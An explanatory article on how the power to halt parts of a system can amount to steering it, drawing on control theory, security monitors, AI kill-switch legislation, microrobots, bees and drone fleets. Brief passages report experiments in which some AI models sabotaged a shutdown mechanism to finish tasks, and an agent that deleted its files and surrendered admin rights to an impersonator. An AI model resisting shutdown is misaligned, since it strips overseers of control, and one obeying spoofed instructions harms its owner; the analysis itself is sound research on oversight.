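# Steering through selective stopping: when the power to abort amounts to the power to redirect

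## What is the difference between the power to stop and the power to redirect?

Steering through selective stopping means directing a system by halting some of its parts while the rest keep going. The tracks of a bulldozer or an early tank, for example, cannot pivot like the front wheels of a car, so the driver steers with two levers, one for each track. Pulling the left lever disconnects the left track from the engine and then brakes it. The right track keeps driving, so the vehicle turns left. Each brake can only slow its track, but because the engine always pushes forward, the driver can use the two brakes to follow a winding road.

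A vehicle that turns this way loses speed, and it may stop on a slope or in soft ground. Brakes also cannot make one track run backwards while the other runs forwards, which is necessary for turning on the spot. Cars use a milder version of the same method. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines electronic stability control as a computer-controlled system that applies the brakes "individually to induce a correcting yaw moment", yaw being rotation about the vertical axis. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*, issued by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, made such systems compulsory on cars, trucks and buses of up to 10,000 pounds.

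People who build or regulate swarms of drones, AI agents and filters over AI outputs often give someone the power to halt the system but not the power to command it. They assume that the power to halt is much smaller. The tracked vehicle is a reason to check that assumption, which requires defining a few terms. The examples below all use an imaginary fleet of twelve survey drones that choose for themselves which stretch of a coast to photograph.

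| Term | Meaning | In the drone fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Stop authority | The power to halt, refuse or withhold something a system would otherwise do, without the power to order anything else | The operator can ground a drone but cannot tell it where to fly |
| Retasking authority | The power to give a system a new goal, target or instruction | The operator sends a drone to photograph an inland town |
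| Selective stopping | Halting some units, steps or outputs and letting others go on, by the stopper's choice | The operator grounds the nine drones heading north and lets the three heading south fly on |
| All-stop | A stop that halts the whole system at once and that nobody can aim at a part of it | One signal grounds all twelve |
| Granularity | The size of the smallest thing that someone can stop separately | One drone if each has its own receiver, four if four drones share one |
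| Repertoire | Everything the system might do if nobody interfered; stopping can only select from it | Any stretch of the coast, but never the inland town |
| Retry | A fresh proposal or output that the system produces after a refusal | A drone whose route the operator has refused proposes another |
| Base rate | How often the system would produce a given action or output if nobody stopped anything | One flight in four heads south |

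A little counting shows how much depends on granularity. If each of the twelve drones is bound for its own stretch of coast, an all-stop leaves the operator with two possible outcomes: all of them fly or none does. Twelve separate stops leave 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096. The operator has gained no new kind of command between the first case and the second, only a finer version of the old one. Retasking authority is larger still, since an operator who can send each drone to any of a hundred places has 100<sup>12</sup> combinations to choose from, and some of them include the inland town. (The count overstates the practical difference, because most of these combinations would be of no use to anybody.)

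In June 2026, the scope of a stop depended on how precisely a company could target it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored full access on 1 July, after it had trained a classifier (a program that sorts requests and blocks some of them) to block the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had objected to. Anthropic could then stop that one method and leave the models running for everyone.

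The reverse problem arises when nobody can stop the whole system. An AI agent may run across a developer's model, a customer's software and a cloud provider's machines. Perez points out that each party can halt only its own part. Every halt therefore leaves something running, whether or not anyone meant to choose what.

### Four acts that all go by the name of stopping

The EU AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez objects to treating stopping as a single act that switches a machine from running to not running. An analysis of steering needs to distinguish at least four acts, because they leave the person who stops the system with different choices afterwards.

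One way to stop a unit or a run is to end it permanently, as when an officer blows up a missile that has strayed off course or an engineer kills a program and discards its work. The decision is irreversible and the unit can't be used again, so someone who steers this way gradually uses up the fleet. Ending can also cause harm. A chemical plant controls heat and pressure while it runs, and an abrupt halt may release them, which is why machinery standards distinguish cutting power immediately from shutting down in a controlled way.

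Pausing keeps the unit but requires a second decision about when and on what terms to restart it. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models turned out to be a nineteen-day pause, and the public model returned with a new safeguard. The law gives little guidance on restarting. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

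Someone with the power to stop a run may also refuse a single step and let the run continue. This is possible because an AI model does not itself act on the world. To send an e-mail, for example, the model produces a request, and a separate program that holds the account password either carries it out or blocks it. If the program blocks it, the agent still has its goal and can try again, which it cannot do once the run has ended. Someone who refuses ten steps in a row and then allows the eleventh has not ordered any step, but the eleventh happens because that person allowed it.

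Withholding a finished output happens later, after the system has done the work, so its immediate effect is on what people see. Anthropic's public model is an imperfect example because its classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and users received that model's answer instead.

Legislation tends to bundle these acts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large developers to be able to stop inference (running the model to answer requests), terminate user access, and suspend access for a single account, user or pattern of use. Some of these powers are more selective than the bill's title suggests. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) lists throttling, which amounts to a partial pause, alongside suspension and shutdown. According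 to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would also have to be able to disable individual capabilities, and might have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Moving services goes beyond stopping, because whoever picks the replacement decides what the service does next and so holds a small amount of retasking authority.

### Why designers favour channels that can only stop

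A channel here is any route by which a command reaches a system. The case for a stop-only channel is that someone who steals it can make the mission fail but supposedly cannot give the system a new one, as they could if the channel carried other orders. The damage would therefore be limited to the loss of the mission.

For the same reason, the power to stop can be given to many people. An escalator's red button can only stop the escalator, so the law can leave it within reach of every passer-by and punish pranks with a fine, as London's railway byelaws do. Similarly, under the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Anadolu, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or halt its model, but the company would carry out the order and officials would get no direct access to its servers. Officials could therefore have a model switched off but couldn't use it themselves. Montesquieu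 made an early constitutional argument for a power to stop that includes no power to write laws. In a text reprinted by the Modern History Sourcebook, he argued that the executive needs a "right of putting a stop" to the encroachments of the legislature.

The case has been studied most carefully for nuclear weapons. Frankel's *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) proposed that each country fit its missiles with a receiver, so that a coded signal could destroy in flight any missile launched by accident or without authority. Officers could already destroy missiles this way during tests. The US Strategic Air Command refused to put such a system on operational missiles, and Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser's explanation that the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in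 midflight. In the terms used here, the fear was that an enemy would gain an all-stop, not the power to redirect the missiles.

Frankel proposed several protections against that fear. The destruct code would be a random string of 32 binary digits, which allows about four billion combinations, and the missile would accept only a limited number of attempts. An enemy with a hundred guesses would have roughly a one in forty million chance of finding the code. Commanders could store the codes in separate places or split each code between several centres. Once they had irrevocably decided on a launch, they could also send a "disable code" to switch off the destruct receiver, which could not then be switched back on remotely.

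These are good answers to the danger of a spoiled mission, but they give less support to the claim that someone who stole the channel could only spoil the mission. For cruise missiles, Frankel suggested that the destruct message might tell the missile to change course for an uninhabited destination, such as an ocean or the North Pole. If the missile stores that destination from the start, a thief can only trigger the diversion, but if the message carries the coordinates, a thief can substitute others and use the stop channel to steer the missile.

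In software, the power to stop can easily grow into the power to do more. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The stranger could do more than stop the agent because the channel accepted any instruction in plain language. A designer could reasonably take the episode as an argument for channels that accept only a stop command.

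Even a channel that meets this standard gives a thief a choice if it carries a separate stop for each unit. Frankel sized his satellite link for fifty distinct destruct codes. If fifty missiles were in flight towards fifty targets, an enemy who held every code could not add a target but could choose which of the fifty the missiles hit. A single code for the whole force would not have offered that choice, but it would have been worse at its intended job of destroying one stray missile and leaving the others alone. The disable code would remove the enemy's choice, but it would also remove the ability to stop the missiles.

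### The argument that a stopper can steer

The fifty codes are an instance of a more general argument, which rests on three premises:

1. The system offers alternatives.
2. The stopper can tell them apart in time.
3. The stopper can halt them one by one.

A person can redirect a process by stopping parts of it if something else keeps it moving, they can see where it is heading, and they can stop each option separately. They let the option they prefer go ahead and halt the rest. The result is the same as if they had ordered that option, provided the process could already produce it. The driver of a tracked vehicle meets all three conditions, because the engine supplies the motion, the driver can see the road, and each track has its own lever. Control theorists have proved exactly when forbidding events is enough to obtain a given behaviour.

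How much power the first premise gives the stopper depends on how often the agent proposes what the stopper wants and on how retries work. If the drone operator wants a flight to the south and each retry is independent of the previous refusal, a base rate of one in four means the operator will go through four proposals on average, including the one accepted. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the average is a thousand. An inland flight never comes up, however many proposals the operator refuses. Real systems may well violate the independence assumption, since an agent can take a refusal into account in its next proposal.

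The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Perez cites a monitor, built by Dhodapkar and Pishori, that detected 94.7% of an agent's violations an average of 3.7 steps ahead, which is ample time to refuse a step. But he also sketches a trading agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The owner may have full authority to stop the agent and still have no options left to choose between. Steering also requires recognising which of several permitted steps would serve the stopper's own ends, and a monitor that recognises violations cannot necessarily do that.

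The third premise concerns granularity, and it also assumes that the system obeys a stop. Anthropic's trouble with nationality shows the difficulty with granularity. On obedience, Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than a hundred thousand trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Perez adds that such tests are stylised and that nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. A stop that the agent cannot reach, such as a revoked password, depends much less on the agent's cooperation.

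The argument that the power to stop can amount to the power to redirect would fail if the system never produced what the stopper wants, if it acted before the stopper could tell the alternatives apart, or if even the smallest available stop blocked the wanted alternative along with the unwanted ones. It would also fail in practice if the wanted alternative came up so rarely, or the system adapted to refusals so well, that the stopper ran out of time or units before getting it.

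## When is forbidding steps enough to obtain any behaviour a system can show?

Control engineers worked on this question in the 1980s, with factories and communication networks in mind. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham survey supervisory control theory, which they founded. It deals with systems that change in jumps, called events, such as a machine starting work, a part reaching a buffer or a network losing a packet. The system under control, or plant, produces these events by itself. A supervisor observes them and decides after each one which of the possible next events to forbid. The supervisor has only stop authority, because it cannot make any event happen. If it leaves three events open, the plant determines which one occurs.

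Even a supervisor with the authority to stop steps cannot prevent some events, such as machine breakdowns and lost packets. Most of the theory follows from Ramadge and Wonham's division of events into those the supervisor can prevent (controllable events, or refusable steps) and those it cannot (uncontrollable events, called unpreventable here).

### The controllability condition

A history is a list of events in the order in which they occurred. Let *B* be the plant's repertoire, written as a set of histories. Let *K* be the set of histories that the supervisor wants to allow, and let pre(*K*) contain every beginning of those histories, including the empty history before anything has happened. Let Σ<sub>u</sub> be the set of unpreventable events. The wanted behaviour *K* is controllable if

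pre(*K*) Σ<sub>u</sub> ∩ *B* ⊆ pre(*K*)

The left-hand side contains every history that the plant can produce and that is a history in the wanted behaviour followed by one unpreventable event. All of these must also lie in the wanted behaviour, so no unpreventable event may lead out of it.

Ramadge and Wonham report that, for any nonempty *K* within *B* that includes all its own beginnings, a supervisor can restrict the plant to precisely the histories in *K* if and only if *K* is controllable. The condition is necessary because, if a breakdown leads out of the wanted behaviour, forbidding other events will not prevent it.

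The condition is sufficient because a supervisor can obtain exactly the wanted behaviour by permitting, after each history, only the refusable steps that keep the plant inside that behaviour. The plant starts inside it, each permitted step keeps it there, and the condition guarantees that unpreventable events do too. The supervisor never forbids a step that belongs to a wanted history, so every wanted history remains possible.

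If the supervisor can prevent every event, Σ<sub>u</sub> is empty, so nothing on the left-hand side can violate the condition and every *K* satisfies it. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, state this as a basic fact about a richer theory, in which the supervisor may also force some events. Forbidding alone is then enough to obtain any part of the plant's behaviour, so the power to force adds nothing to the set of behaviours the supervisor can impose.

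Someone who can refuse each step separately, and who knows what has happened so far, can confine a system to any behaviour it was already capable of. The proof takes one line, and the result holds however complicated the plant is or however peculiar the wanted behaviour is.

### A courier drone at three junctions

Imagine a courier drone that passes three junctions and turns left (L) or right (R) at each, so it has eight possible routes, from LLL to RRR. The operator cannot tell the drone which way to turn but can forbid either turn. To get LLR, the operator forbids right at the first two junctions and left at the third. These prohibitions have the same effect as three commands, and the operator can select any of the other seven routes in the same way.

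The operator may also want to allow several routes, such as all those that end with a left turn. There are 2<sup>8</sup> − 1 = 255 nonempty sets of routes, and the operator can enforce any of them by deciding which turns to forbid based on the turns already taken. A commander who could issue orders would have the same 255 sets to choose from.

If a gust of wind sometimes pushes the drone to the right at the second junction, the operator cannot prevent this by forbidding a right turn. Suppose the operator wants LLR and the drone has turned left at the first junction. The gust can then produce LR, which is not a beginning of LLR, so the condition fails. The operator can no longer guarantee any of the four routes with a left turn in the middle (LLL, LLR, RLL and RLR), although the drone may still fly one of them when there is no gust.

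The operator can still enforce each of the four routes that turn right at the second junction, because the gust can only push the drone where the operator wants it to go. The gust affects larger sets of routes less than single routes. The operator can still enforce a set if, for each first turn the set allows, it also allows a right turn at the second junction. Of the 255 sets, 168 meet this condition.

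An unpreventable event may also make the operator refuse steps that are harmless in themselves. Suppose LR leads over a crowded stadium and the other six routes are acceptable. After a left turn at the first junction, the wind may carry the drone over the stadium, so the operator must refuse that turn. This also rules out LLL and LLR, leaving only the four routes that begin with a right turn.

Ramadge and Wonham prove that if a wanted behaviour is not controllable, it always contains a single largest controllable part. This fallback keeps to every restriction the supervisor wanted and interferes as little as possible. It may be empty, as it is when the operator insists on LLR alone.

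Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where each door is for the cat only or the mouse only. The supervisor never moves either animal, but it can shut every door except one of the cat's. It has to keep the animals from ever being in the same room, ensure that both can always get back to where they started, and otherwise leave them as free as possible. In the solution, either animal may leave its room first. If the cat does, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse does, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse visit only rooms from which it can return.

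### What a forced event adds

Reniers and Cai let the supervisor force certain events, and a forced event pre-empts any other event that could have happened at that moment. This relaxes the controllability condition. After a wanted history, an unpreventable event may now lead out of the wanted behaviour, provided the supervisor can instead force some event that stays inside it. They prove that a supervisor able to both forbid and force events can enforce a behaviour exactly when it meets this weaker condition.

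For the courier drone, the useful forced event is a landing. If the operator can make the drone land at the second junction before the gust reaches it, the first left turn is no longer dangerous and the operator need not forbid it. If the landing ends the flight, the people in the stadium are safe but the parcel does not arrive. If the drone can take off again in still air, the operator can forbid the right turn as before, and all eight routes are available again.

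Refusing take-off is enough to keep a drone on the ground, but a drone in the air has to do something to stop, such as land. In control theory a landing order is therefore a command, although most operators would call it a stop. The power to halt a moving system often includes the power to force one event in this way. Whether that event helps with steering depends on what the system can do afterwards.

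A supervisor may be able to force an event without being able to forbid it, or the reverse. Reniers and Cai give the example of landing a plane. Someone may be able to force the landing, say within fifteen minutes, but nobody can prevent it, because a plane has to come down eventually. A pedestrian has both powers over crossing the street, since he can hurry across ahead of a slow car or give up when a fast one approaches.

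How much forcing helps depends on how quickly the forced event occurs. Reniers and Cai assume that it occurs before any competing event, whereas some earlier work on timed systems assumed only that it could occur before the next clock tick. If the wind acts before the landing signal, the operator must again refuse the first left turn. The same happens if somebody else forbids the landing, perhaps because people are standing on the site. Reniers and Cai note that this differs from ordinary supervision, because a later restriction that removes the forced event makes the unpreventable event it was holding off possible again.

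### What forbidding cannot do even when nothing is unpreventable

The theorem covers only behaviour within the repertoire, and the operator has to know what that repertoire is. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows how a supervisor fails when its model of the plant is wrong. In the paper's example, a machine passes parts to a buffer with room for one. The supervisor prevents an overflow by letting in a new part only when there will be space for it. If the buffer performs its unloading step but the part stays in place, the supervisor treats the buffer as empty, admits another part and causes an overflow. The supervisor could tolerate fifteen of the eighteen faults that a language model listed as physically plausible.

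The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system will do what it is still allowed to do. If an operator forbids every route except LLR, the drone can still hover at the second junction until its battery runs out. Ramadge and Wonham deal with part of this problem by marking some histories as completed tasks. They call a supervised plant nonblocking if every history it can produce has some continuation that completes a task. For the drone, this means that the operator never leaves it at a junction with both turns forbidden. Even then, the plant may never take the steps that would complete the task.

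Reniers and Cai cite the criticism that the theory assumes a plant that acts spontaneously unless someone prevents it, whereas most real machines wait for commands and respond to them. This criticism seems fair for a crane that stands still until its driver moves a lever, but weaker for a drone that already has its delivery orders and will look for a way to carry them out.

Dead ends become more likely when several people can each forbid steps. Ramadge and Wonham show that two supervisors can each be nonblocking on their own and still block the plant together. Suppose the drone has turned left at the first junction. At the second, a noise inspector forbids a left turn and the stadium's owner forbids a right turn. Either ban alone would leave the drone a way to finish its delivery, but together they strand it. An AI agent that runs across several companies' systems could get stuck in the same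 way if each company can halt it.

The supervisor must also be able to tell which events have occurred. If it cannot distinguish between two histories, it has to make the same decision after both. Ramadge and Wonham call a wanted behaviour observable if two histories that look the same to the supervisor never require different decisions about the next event. A supervisor with a partial view can impose a behaviour exactly when the behaviour is both controllable and observable.

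Suppose the drone operator can see that the drone has passed the first junction but not which way it turned, and wants it to turn the same way at the second. The operator would have to forbid a right turn if the drone had gone left, and a left turn if it had gone right, but doesn't know which applies. The operator can still allow only two left turns, by forbidding right at both junctions, or only two right turns, by forbidding left at both. Each option keeps half of the original plan, and neither half contains the other. This illustrates a further result in the survey, that there may be no single best fallback when the operator has only a partial view.

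In this example, poor sight is less of an obstacle to a strict operator, who wants one particular route, than to a lenient one, because the strict operator needs less information. An operator who has forbidden the first right turn knows without seeing it that the drone went left. With the gust, however, the operator can no longer infer the second turn from what they have forbidden.

Finally, someone has to work out which steps to forbid. The calculation is manageable if the plant has few states, but the number of states multiplies with each added component. Twelve machines with three states each together have 3<sup>12</sup>, or 531,441, states. In Ramadge and Wonham's example of a small factory, with three machines and a buffer for three parts, a single supervisor for the whole factory had 96 states. They obtained the same control from a few simple supervisors working side by side, each enforcing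 one rule. They add that the general problem is computationally hard when the supervisor has only a partial view of the plant, so in practice the designer may have to accept a solution that is less than optimal.

### Monitors that end a run, suppress an action or insert one

Computer scientists have asked a similar question about which security policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program and interfering when it is about to break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that can only end the program's run, a class that includes firewalls and most of the protection built into operating systems. These monitors can observe the steps taken so far and the step about to happen, but not what the program would do later or might have done instead.

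Schneider proved that monitors that work by stopping a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Any run that breaks a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and no continuation can repair the violation. For example, the first message sent after reading a file permanently breaks the rule "Send no messages after reading a file". "Nobody waits forever for access" is not a safety property because, however long a user has waited, the next step might still grant access, so a monitor can never detect a violation during the run.

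One of Schneider's examples comes close to steering. A customer pays for a service, and the monitor then permits the seller to do nothing except provide it. The monitor has ruled out every other action, as the operator did with the drone, but it cannot guarantee the service because the seller may stop. Refusals can leave a system to choose between the wanted action and inaction, and whether this compels the action depends on how much the system loses by doing nothing. A seller may have little choice in practice if it earns nothing until it serves the customer, but may be content to do nothing if it has already been paid.

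Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor can't enforce this rule by ending the program, because time keeps passing afterward. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because ending the program also ends the count.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this exception into the theory. It separated actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks and failures, much as Ramadge and Wonham had done for factories. A monitor can enforce the rule that nobody may log in for at least three time units after a failure, since it only has to block logins during that time. It cannot enforce the rule that a delivery must follow every request within three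 time units, because a clock tick breaks the rule when the deadline passes without a delivery, and the monitor can't prevent the tick. In the drone example, the gust at the second junction is also an event that a monitor can't prevent.

Schneider notes that monitors that can only end a run enforce the same policies as monitors that can also notify the program of a violation and let it substitute another step. But ending runs is a cruder way to steer because it can waste many of them. Suppose the courier drone chooses each turn by tossing a fair coin, and the operator wants LLR. If the operator can only ground a drone for good at its first wrong turn, one drone in eight succeeds, so an average of seven are lost before one gets through. If the operator can refuse single turns, one drone is enough. It proposes an average of two turns per junction, or six in all, provided each retry is a fresh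 toss. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) uses such retries with language-model agents, returning each refusal to the model as an error so that it can plan again.

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors with more power. According to its abstract, these monitors can end a program, suppress single actions while letting the program continue, and insert actions of their own. The table applies each power to the case of an operator who wants the drone to fly LLR.

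| Power of the monitor | What the operator can do about a wrong turn | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
| End the run (truncation) | Ground the drone and try again with another | Stop authority |
| Suppress single actions | Refuse the turn and wait for another proposal | Stop authority, with finer granularity |
| Insert actions | Add a turn that the drone did not propose, without being able to cancel one that it did | Limited retasking authority |
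| Suppress and insert (edit automaton) | Replace the wrong turn with the right one | Retasking authority over turns |

Being able to insert steps removes several of the limits on forbidding them. The operator no longer has to wait for a drone that hovers, or for one that almost never proposes a left turn. In Schneider's example, a monitor that can issue refunds could return the customer's money when the seller stops. And if the monitor can insert actions that the program would never have produced, it is no longer limited to behaviour the program could show on its own.

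Suppression and insertion are easy to confuse because a product's developers may describe both as blocking. When Anthropic's classifiers diverted some requests to a weaker model, they suppressed one answer and inserted another. If they had returned only a refusal, they would have used stop authority alone.

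## How can halting individual units steer a swarm?

An operator who refuses one of a courier drone's turns has to wait for the drone to try another. In a swarm, different units are already heading for different places, so the operator can let one course go ahead and halt the rest. Halting a unit may also change what the others do, and the operator can then get results that no unit was pursuing before.

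### Choosing who arrives

Suppose the twelve survey drones set off for four sites along the coast, three to each, and an operator with stop authority wants photographs of only one site, the harbour. The operator grounds the nine drones bound for the other sites. The remaining three visit the harbour and nowhere else, just as if the operator had ordered it, but a commander could have sent all twelve there.

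In general, if a swarm has *N* units and a share *p* of them is already heading for the wanted place, a stopper can get *pN* units there and a commander can get *N*. If the job needs *m* units, the stopper can do it whenever *pN* ≥ *m*, or equivalently

*N*/*m* ≥ 1/*p*

The left-hand side is the swarm's redundancy, or how many times over it could do the job. If a quarter of the drones are bound for the harbour, the fleet must be at least four times as large as the job requires, and with a smaller fleet only a commander can finish the job.

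Many jobs have no fixed minimum number of units, and extra units improve the odds. If each drone has an independent 80% chance of getting a usable photograph in clear weather, three drones succeed about 99% of the time, and the other nine could add less than one percentage point. If fog cuts each drone's chance to 20%, three drones succeed 49% of the time and twelve succeed 93%. A stopper who can leave only three drones on the job is therefore nearly as powerful in clear weather as a commander who can send all twelve, but much weaker in fog.

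Keeping drones away from a place requires grounding far fewer of them than sending them only there. To leave the harbour unvisited, the operator grounds three drones and keeps nine at work. With fifty equally popular sites, the operator grounds 2% of the fleet to exclude one site, but 98% to limit visits to that site alone.

The operator can send more drones to the harbour if grounded drones can take off again and choose a new site. Suppose each relaunched drone picks one of the four sites at random, and the operator lets it fly only if it picks the harbour. After *r* rounds of relaunching, the average number of drones sent to the harbour is 12 − 9(3/4)<sup>*r*</sup>. That is three at the start, about nine after four rounds and about eleven after eight. The operator ends up close to the commander's result, using up time and battery charge instead of drones.

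### Holding some units while a shared signal moves the rest

Robots a fraction of a millimetre long have no room for ordinary motors or sensors. An operator moves them from outside, often with a magnetic field that acts on every robot at once. *Multiple magnetic microrobot control using electrostatic anchoring* (Pawashe, Floyd and Sitti, 2009) describes a way to control such robots separately by holding some of them still. A pulsed magnetic field rocks each robot so that it slips forward in tiny steps. The floor is divided into electrically separate pads, and a high enough voltage on a pad clamps the robot above it so firmly that the field cannot move it.

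The experimental floor had four pads, so the operator could hold at most four robots independently. Stopping a robot took about 700 volts. The clamp could not be used to regulate a robot's speed, because lower voltages did not slow it in proportion and its speed had a small peak near 550 volts.

The operator can clamp every robot but one, drive that robot to its destination, then clamp it and release the next. Robots released together all move in the same direction. In *Microparticle manipulation using multiple untethered magnetic micro-robots on an electrostatic surface*, Floyd, Pawashe and Sitti (2009) had two such robots, each a quarter of a millimetre long, work together to move microspheres.

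The special floor has drawbacks. *Control Methodologies for a Heterogeneous Group of Untethered Magnetic Micro-Robots* (2011) explains that the robots must keep a minimum distance from each other, and that the electric fields break down in the salty fluids that living tissue needs. Floyd, Diller and colleagues therefore left out the floor and built robots that differed in shape or magnetisation, so that a weak field, for example, moves only the strongly magnetised ones. They could move subgroups this way but could not control each robot entirely separately.

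Floyd and colleagues also describe an earlier system by Donald and colleagues, with up to four robots and five control signals. Depending on the signal, zero to four robots circle while the others travel straight. A circling robot makes no progress, so circling serves as a halt, although it takes up more room than standing still.

Walls can also hold individual robots in place. In *Algorithms For Shaping a Particle Swarm With a Shared Control Input*, Shahrokhi, Mahadev and Becker (2016) assumed walls so rough that a robot pushed against one stays put while the free robots move. They proved that two such walls at right angles are enough to place two robots anywhere in a rectangle, and extended the method to any number of robots within part of the workspace. In simulations with 8 to 862 robots, the total distance moved grew with the square of the number of robots, and random disturbances made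 the method less accurate.

It is less clear how well such methods work for very large swarms. *Group-based control* puts each robot in a different combination of groups, so an operator can tell robots apart without a separate channel for each. *Group-based control of large-scale micro-robot swarms with on-board Physical Finite-State Machines* (2022) reports numerical experiments in which the operator could bring the robots to arbitrary positions, but there is still no formal proof. *Modeling and Control of Magnetic Forces between Microrobots* (2025) still names controlling robots independently with a shared signal as the main challenge.

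The operator in these experiments also chooses the direction of the shared drive, which goes beyond the power to stop units. Someone who controls only the stops can still steer if the drive goes in enough directions. Suppose a transmitter sends all twelve survey drones ten minutes east, then ten north, ten west and ten south, at one kilometre a minute. If no drone is stopped, each finishes where it started. Someone who can make any drone hover and then release it can place each one anywhere within ten kilometres east or west, and ten kilometres north or south, of its starting point.

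To finish seven kilometres west and two north, for instance, a drone hovers through the eastward leg, flies two minutes of the northward leg and seven of the westward one, and hovers through the last leg. The stopper can send all twelve drones to different destinations without losing any. A stopper who could only end flights would have much less choice, since each drone would come down somewhere on the square path. The method also requires that a hovering drone skip the instructions it misses, because a drone that stored them and carried them out later would fly the same path with a delay.

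Halting can steer even a unit that turns at random. *Hot Microswimmers* (2018) describes photon nudging, in which a laser heats a microscopic particle and propels it in whatever direction it is facing. Collisions with the surrounding molecules turn the particle at random. The operator cannot turn it, but watches it and switches the laser on only when it faces within a chosen angle of the target. The particle reaches the target in short bursts, and the operator can guide it along a path by setting a series of targets.

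A simple calculation shows what the operator gives up by not being able to turn the particle. If it moves in a flat dish, faces every direction equally often and has speed *v* under the laser, and if the operator accepts headings within an angle *θ* of the target, its average speed towards the target is

(*v*/2π) ∫<sub>−*θ*</sub><sup>*θ*</sup> cos *φ* d*φ* = *v* sin *θ*/π

The average speed towards the target is largest at *θ* = 90 degrees, when the operator accepts any heading that brings the particle closer. Even then it is only *v*/π, or 32% of the speed possible if the operator could point the particle straight at the target. A limit of 30 degrees halves the speed to 16%, but about 95% of the laser-driven movement is then towards the target, compared with 64% at 90 degrees. *External control strategies for self-propelled particles* (2016) uses simulations to compare steering rules by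 the time they take and the energy they use for propulsion.

### Silencing part of a vote

An operator can also steer a group that decides together by halting some of its members, which changes the group's decision. For example, nine drones might choose a common heading by averaging their proposals, which run from −40 to +40 degrees in steps of ten. The average is 0, straight ahead. If the operator halts the drones that propose −40, −30 and −20, the remaining proposals average +15 degrees, and the other six drones all fly on that heading, though none of them proposed it.

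Each time the operator halts the drone with the lowest remaining proposal, the group's heading rises by another five degrees, until only the drone at +40 is left. The operator can never turn the group further than the most extreme proposal, whereas a commander could order +90. If the operator can withhold a drone's message without grounding the drone, the three silenced drones can still follow the group's decision, and all nine fly at +15.

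Majority voting can greatly increase the effect of a few halts. If five drones vote for north and four for south, an operator who halts two northern voters sends the rest south. If the vote is eight to one, the operator has to halt all eight northern voters, which leaves only one drone to go south.

Honeybees use similar stop signals when a swarm chooses a new home. Several hundred scouts search for nest sites, and each successful scout advertises her find with a waggle dance that recruits others. A scout who objects butts her head against the dancer while giving a short buzz. One signal rarely ends a dance, but several together make the dancer more likely to stop. In close-up recordings of 40 dancers, 23 received a total of 109 signals, and those 23 stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after their first signal.

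To find out which scouts send stop signals to which dancers, biologists gave two swarms, one after the other, a choice of two identical nest boxes on an island with no natural nesting holes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the rival box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. Once a swarm had chosen and was preparing to leave, this bias disappeared, and dancers received 185 signals from the rival box's scouts and 210 from their own box's scouts.

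The biologists then gave two more swarms only one box each. During the decision, 26% of the 38 dancers in these swarms received stop signals, compared with 66% of the 74 dancers in the swarms with two boxes. This supports the view that scouts use the signals mainly against dancers for a competing site, although four swarms are a small sample. Nobody knows how a scout recognises which site a dancer is advertising.

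In the biologists' mathematical model, the outcome depends on which dancers the scouts stop. If scouts stop dancers regardless of which site they advertise, a swarm facing two equally good sites can stay evenly split and never leave. If scouts mainly stop dancers advertising the other site, and do so often enough, a small lead for one site grows until the swarm settles on it. When the sites differ enough in quality, the swarm chooses the better one.

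Scouts on both sides send the signals, and nobody in the hive directs them. The model does not include an outsider who silences only one side. In a swarm with an unstable balance, though, such an outsider could presumably decide the outcome with only a few early stops, because the scouts' own signals would then enlarge the lead.

### Letting the swarm reassign the work

Many swarms have a rule for covering the work of a lost unit. Someone who knows the rule can send one drone somewhere new without giving it an order, by choosing which other drone to halt.

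*LAEI* (2026) describes a fleet managed by a mothership. One sign the mothership uses to judge that a drone has failed is the loss of its regular status signals. The mothership spreads sample points over the original goal region and divides them into as many clusters as there are surviving drones. The centre of each cluster becomes a new destination. After small adjustments to improve coverage, the mothership assigns drones to destinations so that they fly the shortest total distance.

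Under such a rule, four drones covering a straight twelve-kilometre stretch of coast might be stationed 1.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 10.5 kilometres from its western end. After any one loss, the best positions for the remaining three are at 2, 6 and 10 kilometres. If the stopper halts the westernmost drone, the drone at 4.5 flies west to 2, but if the stopper halts the easternmost, it flies east to 6. The stopper can therefore choose which way that drone flies by choosing which other drone to halt.

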